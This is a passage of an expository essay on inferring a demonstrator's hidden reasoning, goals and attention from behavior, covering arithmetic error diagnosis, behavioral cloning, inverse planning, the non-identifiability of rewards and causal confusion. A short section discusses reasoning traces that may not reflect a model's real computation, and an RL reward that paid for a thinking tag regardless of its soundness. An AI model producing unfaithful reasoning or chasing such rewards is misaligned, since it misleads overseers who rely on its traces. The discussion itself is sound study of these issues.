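# Inferring a demonstrator's hidden thinking from observed behavior

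## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill by watching someone perform it. The *demonstrator* performs the skill, and the *learner* watches and tries to infer or reproduce the performance. Either can be a person or a machine. The learner sees behavior, such as digits on a page, moves on a chessboard or the path of a robot's gripper. The demonstrator produces that behavior through *cognitive operations*, which are steps in a mind or a machine such as attending to an object, considering a move or carrying a digit. Most of these steps are not visible. Psychologists, teachers and engineers have all built methods for inferring them, and for training machines on whatever record of them exists.

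Two people can add 38 and 47 by different methods and both get 85. One works in columns, adding 8 + 7 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8. The other rounds 38 up to 40, adds 47 to get 87, and subtracts the extra 2. Someone who sees only the correct answers can't tell the methods apart, but a mistake can reveal which one was used. Forgetting the carry gives 75, while forgetting to subtract the 2 gives 87.

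### Same answer, different method

Two systems have *input-output equivalence* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of method. They have *process equivalence* if they also reach those outputs by the same intermediate operations. When neither makes a mistake, the two adders have input-output equivalence but not process equivalence.

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguishes two kinds of theories of the mind. A theory is "weakly equivalent" to a person if it accounts only for their input-output behavior, and is proposed as "strongly equivalent" if it also gives the algorithm behind that behavior. In his example, computers add in binary, using operations that schools don't teach, so a machine that always adds correctly can still be a poor model of how people add.

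Whether two processes are equivalent depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Two people adding in columns may go through the same columns in the same order, while one remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 and the other counts it out on fingers. Their methods match at the level of columns but differ in how they add the digits. Pylyshyn proposes identifying the basic operations available to a system (its architecture) and describing its method in terms of those. Nobody has a complete list of these operations for people, so anyone claiming that two minds work "the same way" needs to specify the level of detail.

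A demonstrator's answers alone cannot show, at any level of detail, how the demonstrator reached them. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out that if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do, because adding a useless step and then undoing it makes a new algorithm. Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for cases like this, where several hidden processes fit the same observations equally well. Formal results extend it from arithmetic to goals and beliefs.

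How a demonstrator reaches an answer doesn't matter to a learner who only wants correct sums. It matters for predicting the demonstrator's answers on cases that the demonstration did not include. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who carried correctly but never reset the carry to zero, so each carry was added to the ones before it. (A child who counts carries on fingers and forgets to fold them back would make this error.) That pupil gets 38 + 47 right, but the same procedure gives 1345 for 328 + 917, where the true sum is 1245. A learner who watched only two-digit sums would see only correct answers and have no reason to expect the error.

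Pylyshyn illustrates this with an imaginary box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical spikes. An observer who doesn't know this sees only that a double spike normally comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order flips. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would be easy to write a program that reproduces it perfectly. But if the box switched to German, the regularity would disappear and the program would still produce it, because the program matches the box only in the setting where it was observed.

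Anyone who has to teach or correct the skill has a more practical reason to care. Another pupil in the report by Brown and colleagues wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit whenever a column added up to ten or more. The teacher believed for a good part of the school year that this pupil's mistakes were random. Given a word problem about a family trip, the pupil correctly set up 2975 + 1828, worked it out on scratch paper and handed in 3191 (the true sum is 4803). The teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that the pupil also had trouble with word problems. The teacher had misdiagnosed the same faulty step twice, and extra lessons on word problems would not have fixed it.

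Some evidence also links the method a person uses to how well their skill extends to new problems. In *A Longitudinal Study of Invention and Understanding in Children's Multidigit Addition*, Carpenter, Franke and colleagues followed 82 children for three years and interviewed each of them five times. Children who used strategies they had invented before they learned the standard algorithms were better at extending their knowledge to new situations than children who began with the algorithms. The researchers did not assign the methods, though, so the children who invented strategies may have done so because they already understood numbers better. In that case, the invented method would be a sign of their understanding rather than its source.

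### Working backwards from a mistake

Suppose the learner sees the answer 87 and wants to know which method produced it. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which states how much to believe a hypothesis after seeing some data:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(data)

The bar means "given". P(hypothesis) is the *prior*, the degree of belief before seeing the data. P(data | hypothesis) is the *likelihood*, the chance of seeing this data if the hypothesis were true. P(data) is the total chance of seeing the data, summed over every hypothesis under consideration. Dividing by it makes the final beliefs, called the *posterior*, add up to 1.

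Now some invented numbers. Say that 80% of people add in columns and 20% round, that a column adder has a 0.001 chance of answering 87 to this sum, and that a rounder has a 0.05 chance. Then:

P(rounding | 87) = (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8) = 0.01 ÷ 0.0108 ≈ 0.93

In a group of 10,000 people, 8 of the 8,000 column adders would write 87, and so would 100 of the 2,000 rounders. Rounders would then be 100 of the 108 people who write 87, so seeing this one wrong answer raises the probability that a person is a rounder from 0.2 to about 0.93.

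The correct answer, 85, would have barely changed an observer's belief about the method. If column adders get 85 with probability 0.95 and rounders with probability 0.90, seeing 85 lowers the probability of rounding from 0.20 to about 0.19. Skilled performance is therefore poor evidence about method, which is a problem because learners usually pick demonstrators for their skill.

The calculation is weak because it divides belief only among the hypotheses someone thought to include. A column adder who misread 38 as 40 would also write 87. If misreadings are common, 0.001 is too low and 0.93 is too high.

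Some mistakes have more than one possible explanation. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a student who answers −4 to (−2)². The student may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign in front, or may have multiplied −2 by the exponent. Both rules give −4, so the answer gives an observer no reason to favor either one. A second question can separate them. On (−3)², the first rule gives −9 and the second gives −6, while the correct answer is 9. Choosing the second question needs some care, because on (−2)³ the first rule gives −8, which is correct, and the student's mistake would not show.

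Computer scientists have automated this kind of diagnosis. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built a system that examines students' answers and infers how they are wrongly combining basic skills. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, applied Bayesian inference to the steps that students write while solving equations. They used *inverse planning*, a general method for inferring goals, beliefs or other hidden states by working out which of them would make a planner act as observed. Written steps reveal much more than a final answer does, because each line narrows down what the student could have been doing.

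### Copying the actions

Much of machine learning skips the diagnosis and copies the behavior directly. The simplest way to do so is *behavioral cloning*. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions from a demonstrator and then fit a function, the *policy*, that maps the one to the other. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this as ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrator's actions as the correct labels. In the usual version the policy π assigns a probability to each action a in each situation s, and training adjusts the policy to minimize

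− Σ log π(a | s)

summed over all the demonstrated pairs. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Nothing in the formula refers to why the demonstrator did it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same observation about goals: behavioral cloning learns the mapping without modeling the reward that the demonstrator was after. Fit a policy to a thousand sums and their correct answers, and it makes no difference whether a column adder or a rounder supplied them.

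A robot trained on demonstrations might grip a cup slightly off center, which the demonstrator never did. Its camera now shows a scene that no demonstration contains. The policy has no example to follow, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the scene after that even less familiar. Engineers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those the robot encounters *covariate shift*. Because of it, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns, a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself. The survey attributes such failures to problems like gaps in the data rather than to supervised learning itself, and more demonstrations of recovery from bad grips would certainly help. But a human demonstrator could probably have rescued the cup without having practiced that exact rescue, by using knowledge of cups and gravity that the recorded pairs do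 not contain.

### How a language model learns

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model to give high probability to each next token, given the tokens before it, across an enormous body of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they do the same with a curated set of instructions and good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, which often follows, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reserves the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards that come from programs, such as one that runs a test on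 generated code or compares an answer with the correct one.

Pretraining and fine-tuning use the formula for behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The demonstrators are the people or other models who wrote the text. Reinforcement learning has no demonstrator to match, and any behavior that earns the reward is acceptable.

Sometimes the text includes a *reasoning trace*, the written intermediate steps before an answer. When a language model writes these steps, they are also called a *chain of thought*. The column adder's trace might be "8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1, 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so 85". *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes one experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on chains of thought and answers, then trained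 it with reinforcement learning. The reward gave 5 points for a tag marking the answer, 5 for a tag marking the thinking, 20 for a correct answer in part of the response and 100 for a correct answer in the right place. The model therefore earned points for including a section of thinking, whether or not the thinking was sound or had anything to do with the answer.

### Four things and three gaps

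It is easy to watch a model write out a tidy column addition and to say that it has learned to reason like the person who taught it. That sentence runs together four different things:

1. The demonstrator's thinking: the operations that actually produced the demonstrator's answer.
2. The demonstrator's record of that thinking: written working, a spoken commentary, or some other account.
3. The learner's imitation of the record: the steps that the learner writes down in its turn.
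4. The learner's own computation: the operations that actually produce the learner's answer.

A *recording gap* separates the demonstrator's thinking from the record. A pupil may solve an arithmetic problem by rounding in their head, then write it out in columns because the teacher gives marks for columns. The record can also be wrong when the demonstrator is sincere. Pylyshyn notes that people describing their own problem solving can report what they think they were doing instead of what they were doing, and that most of the processes that produce thought are not open to introspection.

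A *copying gap* is a difference between the record and the learner's imitation of it. A learner could copy the look of column addition without learning the rule, and write "carry 1" above every tens column whether or not the units overflow. It would then get 38 + 47 right but get 87 instead of 77 for 32 + 45. This can happen even when the demonstrator's record is perfectly accurate.

The *computation gap* is the difference between the steps a learner writes and the process that produces its answer. A learner that has memorized 38 + 47 = 85 can write correct column-addition steps even though its answer does not depend on them. Tests of a trace's *faithfulness*, meaning whether it reports the computation that produced the answer, are meant to detect this gap.

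Each gap can open while the other two stay closed. Of the usual training scores, the cloning formula measures only the copying gap, and only on the examples in the data, while a reward for correct answers measures none of the three. Open gaps can also cancel out. For example, a demonstrator might solve a problem by rounding but write out the column method, and a learner might copy the written columns perfectly while its own computation rounds. The demonstrator and learner then have process equivalence, even though the written steps don't describe how either of them reached the answer.

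## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions, and what actions cannot settle

Most demonstrators leave no written record of their reasoning. Someone who sees a neighbor walk to the corner, stop and turn back can usually guess, from the path alone, what the neighbor wanted and what changed. Inverse planning makes such guesses by calculation. It uses a model of planning, a rule for how often the planner errs, and Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the action.

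### Running a planner backwards

The usual planning model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a *reward*, which is a number for how good or bad an action is in a given state. In a maze, the state is the walker's position, and each step has a small negative reward until the walker reaches the goal. The *value* of an action is the total reward a planner can expect from taking it and planning well afterwards. A step toward the goal has a higher value than a step away from it because fewer negative rewards follow.

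A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. People don't, so researchers usually assume a softer rule:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each exp(…) by the sum of these terms over all available actions gives probabilities. β (beta) sets how reliably the planner picks the better action. At β = 0 the planner chooses at random, and at a very large β it almost always picks the better action.

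Take a walker at a fork who can step left or right and may be heading for goal A or goal B. Both goals are equally likely at first, and β = 1. If the goal is A, stepping left is worth 2 more than stepping right. If the goal is B, it is worth 2 less. Only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to both values cancels out. The rule gives:

P(left | A) = e² ÷ (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(left | B) = e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + 1) ≈ 0.12

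The walker steps left. By Bayes' rule:

P(A | left) = (0.88 × 0.5) ÷ (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

If the walker then faces the same choice and goes left again, the likelihoods multiply:

P(A | left, left) = 0.88² ÷ (0.88² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

These figures depend on β. With β = 0.5 the first step would give only 0.73, and with β = 3 it would give more than 0.99, so an observer who overestimates how carefully the walker chooses will become too confident. The observer also can't infer β and the strength of the walker's desire separately from the steps, because the formula contains only their product. A walker with β = 2 for whom left is worth 1 more behaves exactly like a walker with β = 1 for whom it is worth 2 more.

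A close relative of this method in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates a whole reward function from the demonstrator's behavior instead of choosing among a few goals. Unlike a cloned policy, a reward function can guide a planner where no demonstrator has been, such as on a new road. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Its developers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

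### What people infer from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's guesses follow this calculation. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

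The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a solid wall, viewers rated goals A and B about equally, since the shortest path to either led that way. When it went around a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because a dot heading for B would have gone straight through. The dot took the same path in both cases, but viewers drew different inferences because the gap offered a route that it didn't take.

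The researchers compared three planning models, each with different assumptions about goals, with a simple heuristic that picks whatever the dot last moved toward. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched a dot travel to its goal up to four times and predicted its path from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

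| Assumption about the goal | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic comes very close to the best planning model in the first experiment because most paths point at one goal from start to finish. It fails when the last few steps fit two goals equally well. Viewers who had seen the dot go around the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B at that point, while the heuristic gave the two goals about the same probability.

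No single assumption about goals worked best in all three experiments. Allowing goals to change worked best in the first two, but it did badly in the third, where a dot kept detouring through the same spot and viewers took the spot for a planned stop. Adding enough stops can explain any path perfectly, so Baker and colleagues gave goals with stops a lower prior probability. Overcoming that prior took a long detour repeated from different starting points, rather than a single small wobble. The best model's best-fitting β was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third.

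These correlations compare the models with the observers, not with a demonstrator. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no planner whose thinking the observers could get right or wrong.

### Adding beliefs

A walker in these mazes can see everything, but real people act on what they believe, and a false belief can send them the wrong way. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that jointly infers what a person wants, believes and has seen.

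In their example, a hungry student is on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes visit. The student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but walks past it and around a building to look at the far spot. The Lebanese truck is there, and the student goes back to the Korean truck. Viewers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

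To reach that conclusion, the model breaks the event into parts:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

From right to left, the first factor is the observer's prior over what the student believes and wants and where the trucks are. The second describes what the student can see from a given place, the third updates the belief after the student looks, and the last is the softmax choice rule for a planner who acts on that belief.

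In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with their desire ratings and at 0.78 with their belief ratings. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are correlated at 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A version with no penalty for walking correlated at only 0.10 for beliefs.

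A heuristic based only on the student's movements, with no mental states, predicted the belief ratings almost as well as the full model (0.77). Its predictions fell mostly into two clumps, and they benefited from the researchers fitting its ten weights to people's ratings. Even so, the first experiment alone is weak evidence that people reason about beliefs by inverting a planner. The second experiment, in which 176 people saw only a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts stood, is stronger evidence. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement heuristic 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights.

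Baker and colleagues also generated five scenes in which the student's path made no sense for a rational planner, but left them out of the analysis. The model's good fit therefore applies only to paths that make sense for a rational planner. They add that the model describes which inferences people reach, not the steps by which they reach them. An observer could consider every combination of belief and desire at once, or settle on a desire first and infer the belief from it. In Pylyshyn's terms, the model is intended to be only weakly equivalent to the observer.

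### Inferring a task from a few robot demonstrations

In the food-truck study, the researchers listed the possible goals in advance, but a robot in someone's kitchen has no such list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) replaces the list with an open-ended set of short Python programs, each expressing an intention such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". Given the objects in a scene, a program returns goals, their order and any constraints on the movement.

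The method starts with one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) proposes candidate programs, each representing a possible intention. For each program, planning software works out what a sensible demonstrator with that intention might have done, including strategies the real demonstrator did not use. The software then scores the program by how likely the actual demonstration would be if the program were correct. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise the candidates, and the cycle repeats. In a new scene, the robot runs the best program and plans new movements.

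The score uses the choice rule twice, with one β governing which strategy the demonstrator picks and another governing how efficiently the demonstrator carries it out. As with the gap in the wall, a detour supports an intended stop only if a more direct plan was available. A program also scores higher for ruling out movements the demonstrator did not make. Few of the movements that put a mug on a coaster happen to keep it upright the whole way, so a demonstration that does is strong evidence for a program that requires it.

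On 25 simulated tasks about moving and arranging objects, the inferred programs produced the right behavior in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. The vision-language model without the planner's scores did so 19% and 22% of the time. On ten harder tasks with conditions and counting, the inferred programs succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 14% for the model alone. People who watched the demonstrations and described the task in words also made many errors. The system matched them when it could offer its five best explanations, but this comparison favors the system because each person's answer counted only once.

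Zandonati and colleagues then tested the system on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks. It found a program equivalent to the intended task for three of the four, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Its plans achieved the task in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three, before counting failures such as dropped objects. Without the rationality score, the success rate after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. Four tasks are too few to say how often the method would work in general.

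The robot can learn the demonstrator's goal from a correct program, but not the method the demonstrator used to pursue it. The same program would fit someone who compares utensils two at a time and someone who grabs whichever looks biggest.

### Three explanations of the same behavior

Every method described so far assumes that the demonstrator plans reasonably well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and considered an observer who tries to learn the demonstrator's planning ability and reward together. They concluded that the observer cannot determine either one from behavior alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every situation.

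A *planner* is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. If the student goes to the Korean truck every day when the Lebanese truck is always available, at least three pairs of planner and reward produce that policy.

| Planner | Reward for Korean food | Reward for Lebanese food | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | +1 | −1 | Korean |
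| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | +1 | Korean |
| Fixed habit: always goes to the Korean truck | 0 | 0 | Korean |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Behavior can rule out a pair only if the pair predicts something that the demonstrator doesn't do. Call the remaining pairs *compatible*.
2. Every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair. For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy anyway.
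3. If a planner with reward R is compatible, so is its mirror image, which does with −R whatever the original does with R.
4. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove these rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any compatible pair can generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed habit consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, which puts it close to the minimum. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the original.
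5. The explanation that people would accept as correct is probably more complex than the fixed habit. It has to say how far each choice reflects a bias instead of a preference. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which operations like flipping a sign take little code. They also show that the fixed habit survives if the measure of simplicity includes running time. They offer the fifth step as a conjecture, on the grounds that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple recipe for separating preferences from mistakes. This step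 is the most open to doubt, but the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on it.

Under Bayes' rule, more data won't help, because all three explanations assign the same probability to everything the student does. The likelihoods cancel and only the priors remain. An observer who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of the rational explanation over its mirror image will still be at 99 to 1 after watching a thousand lunches. The softmax rule has the same symmetry in a single choice, because β = 1 with a value of 2 gives the same choice probabilities as β = −1 with a value of −2. Inverse planning avoids the problem only because researchers restrict β to positive values.

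A robot can use any row of the table to predict where the student will walk, but the choice of row matters if the robot has to fetch the student's lunch. If it acts on the second row, it will bring the food the student dislikes, and if it acts on the third, it has no reason to choose one food over the other.

### A reward that fits anything

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer preferences from people's decisions over time, such as when to trade in a car, to predict the effects of a policy like a new tax. Rawat and Rust show that the standard dynamic discrete choice model leads to the same softmax formula as inverse reinforcement learning.

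The two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' model, people always take the option that is best for them, but the researcher can't see some of their reasons. In the other field's model, people make errors or like some variety. A driver who takes the back road one day in five could be avoiding a school run that nobody recorded or could be choosing carelessly, and the choice probabilities are the same either way.

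Even if the observer assumes rational planning, many rewards fit. The easiest to construct is the logarithm of the policy:

reward(state, action) = log P(action | state)

Suppose a driver takes the highway 80% of the time and the back road 20%. If each route's reward is the log of its probability, the rewards are log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. With β = 1, the softmax rule takes the exponential of each reward, which gives back 0.8 and 0.2. In this model, a state's value is the log of the sum of these exponentials. They sum to 1 and log 1 = 0, so future states add nothing and the formula reproduces the driver's behavior exactly. The same method works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

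The log-policy reward is behavioral cloning written as a reward, so its predictions can fail when the world changes. If roadworks double the travel time on the highway, a driver who wants to get home quickly will switch to the back road. The log-policy reward still predicts the highway 80% of the time, because it rewards taking the highway instead of getting home.

This example belongs to a large family. For any reward, choosing an arbitrary number h for each state and adding (discount × expected h of the next state − h of the current state) to the reward for each action produces another reward that explains the original behavior equally well. The *discount* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner gains a bonus on entering each state and loses it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel over any route and the best choices stay the same. In an environment where actions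 have different consequences, the bonuses may no longer cancel, and the rewards' predictions can differ.

### Assuming a sensible planner

Researchers can rule out strange planners from the start by assuming that β is positive, and often also that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the real probabilities. Economists may also fix the reward of one action in each state. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Fixing one reward per state leaves 20 unknowns, which the observer can solve for given the discount and the probabilities of moving between states.

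Rawat and Rust call this step "far from innocuous". If the fixed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the observed behavior perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the assumption is right. The model may then mispredict what people do under new conditions.

In some settings, researchers can be confident about the demonstrator's reward. Professional tennis players want to win their service games, and *Rawat and Rust* cite work that used this goal to infer servers' beliefs about their chances of winning with each serve direction. Researchers can also build specific human limits into the planner, such as limited attention or computation, as long as they know which limits to include.

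Habits make it harder to infer goals and beliefs from actions. For example, a commuter may keep driving the old route home after a shortcut opens. An observer who assumes rational planning must conclude that the commuter either prefers the longer road or does not know about the shorter one. But the commuter may know about the shortcut, want to get home sooner, and still take the old route out of habit.

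Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, asked whether observers allow for this. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home either two or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight, so repetition made only a small difference. The researchers compare this with a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after nine trips, overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened. The comparison is rough because the mazes and the people were different, but it suggests that observers expect more planning than they should.

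The viewers understood the concept of habit but were slow to use it. When they learned that the commuter had ignored the shortcut, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group explained it in words like "routine" or "autopilot". In a later version, the question mentioned habits, and predictions that the commuter would stick to the old route rose with the number of past trips, leveling off at around one half. Without that prompt, the number of trips had no significant effect on predictions.

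Participants thought of the idea more easily in a different setting. A new employee hears that an office door will jam if anyone turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way the employee would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 when the knobs at the employee's home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned counter-clockwise. In the second case, participants leaned toward predicting that the employee would turn the knob the wrong way despite the warning.

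Baker and colleagues had a similar worry about their food-truck study. A model that inverts rational planning could accurately describe how people interpret each other's actions even if people don't act that way. Observers' judgments may match one another, and the model's output, because they all rest on the same mistake.

### Watching in more than one environment

Another response is to watch the same demonstrator under different conditions, which works well for rational planners. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the reward, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The bonuses that cancel in one environment don't cancel in the other, so nearly all false rewards fail to explain the demonstrator's actions in at least one. The proof requires the demonstrator to have the same reward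 in both environments and to plan in the assumed way.

Without the assumption about planning, the result no longer holds. The two environments can be treated as regions of one larger environment, where the demonstrator has a single policy and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. The anti-rational student with reversed tastes goes wherever the rational student goes on every campus.

Observing the student in new environments can rule out a simple fixed habit. If the Korean truck is absent one day and the student eats at the Lebanese truck, "always go to the Korean truck" is false, and the rule must become "go to the Korean truck, or the Lebanese one if the Korean truck is absent". After enough days, the shortest way to write the rule may be to rank the trucks and choose the highest-ranked one present. If so, the supposed habit contains the same calculation as the rational planner,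 and the two differ only in whether the observer calls the ranking a preference. The dispute is therefore partly about which steps the demonstrator goes through and partly about what to call them.

Psychologists often test for habits by changing conditions. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, paired the food with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while those with extensive training continued. The natural interpretation is that long practice had turned a plan into a habit, but a rat that had come to enjoy pressing levers for its own sake would behave the same way. Most people would reject that second explanation as far-fetched, and they would probably be right, but their judgment relies on an assumption about what rats are likely to want.

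Armstrong and Mindermann think that people constantly infer each other's goals from their actions. Human observers face the same problem as machines, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the data and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a minimal set of them into machines. A single normative assumption would be enough to rule out the anti-rational student.

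### Looking at how the choice was made

The remaining response is to collect *process data*, evidence gathered while the person is deciding. Two explanations that predict the same action may still predict different pauses, glances or intermediate steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he probably holds the tens.

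If Alice were a computer program, her code could distinguish the two explanations. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But the code helps only if an observer knows what its variables stand for, and neurons have no labels. Even seeing the steps does not always settle the sign of a reward. A program that picks the action with the lowest score could be minimizing a cost or perversely minimizing a benefit, because the arithmetic is the same.

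People already treat some process data as evidence. In another version of the doorknob study, Gershman and colleagues told participants either that the employee turned the knob at once or that the employee hesitated first. For an employee with the wrong habit from home, the average prediction was 33 without the hesitation and 64 with it, so participants expected the mistake when the employee turned the knob at once and the correct turn when the employee hesitated. For an employee whose knobs at home turned clockwise, hesitation made no difference (85 and 84). The participants took hesitation as a sign of planning, which is reasonable, though a real employee might also pause because their phone buzzed.

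Like her code, Alice's gaze could show an observer how she decides. Suppose that players who go by the cards look at the table just before calling 80% of the time, and players who go by their opponent do so 30% of the time. If both explanations start out equally likely, seeing Alice look at the table just before she calls raises the probability that she is going by the cards to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73. The call alone would have left it at 0.5. The two percentages are invented. To measure them, a researcher would need players whose way of deciding was already known.

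## Inferring what a demonstrator attended to

A recording of a demonstration contains more than the demonstrator noticed. A driver's camera may record parked cars, shop signs and a pedestrian stepping off the curb, but the driver brakes only because of the pedestrian. Since the recording doesn't mark the pedestrian as the reason, a learner that copies the braking can pick the wrong reason and still match every demonstration almost perfectly.

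### Learning the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two policies cloned from the same driving data. One is trained on images that show the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both do well in training, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first policy has learned to brake when the light is on.

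Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 30 of them in a row, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" misses the first frame of braking and brakes for one frame too long, so it agrees with the driver on 998 of the 1,000 frames. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on, so it never brakes.

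Engineers call this failure *causal confusion*. The learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on its cause. One symptom is that extra information makes the learner worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a policy given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The policy with the path predicted unseen demonstrations better, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average). A car's recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the policy learns to repeat the previous action.

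Some researchers blame covariate shift instead. The two diagnoses overlap, since a wrong cue does little harm until the policy's own actions change its observations. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe these failures as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They trained a small network to correct a large robot policy, using the moments when a human operator took over. When the small network received the large policy's intended action as an input, it learned to cancel that action and imitate the operator from scratch. Leaving out that input was enough for it to learn useful corrections, and two hours of human data raised the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

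Removing an input works when engineers know which one is misleading. A street scene has too many possibly misleading inputs for engineers to tell, so it would help to know what the driver was attending to.

### Planning with a few objects in mind

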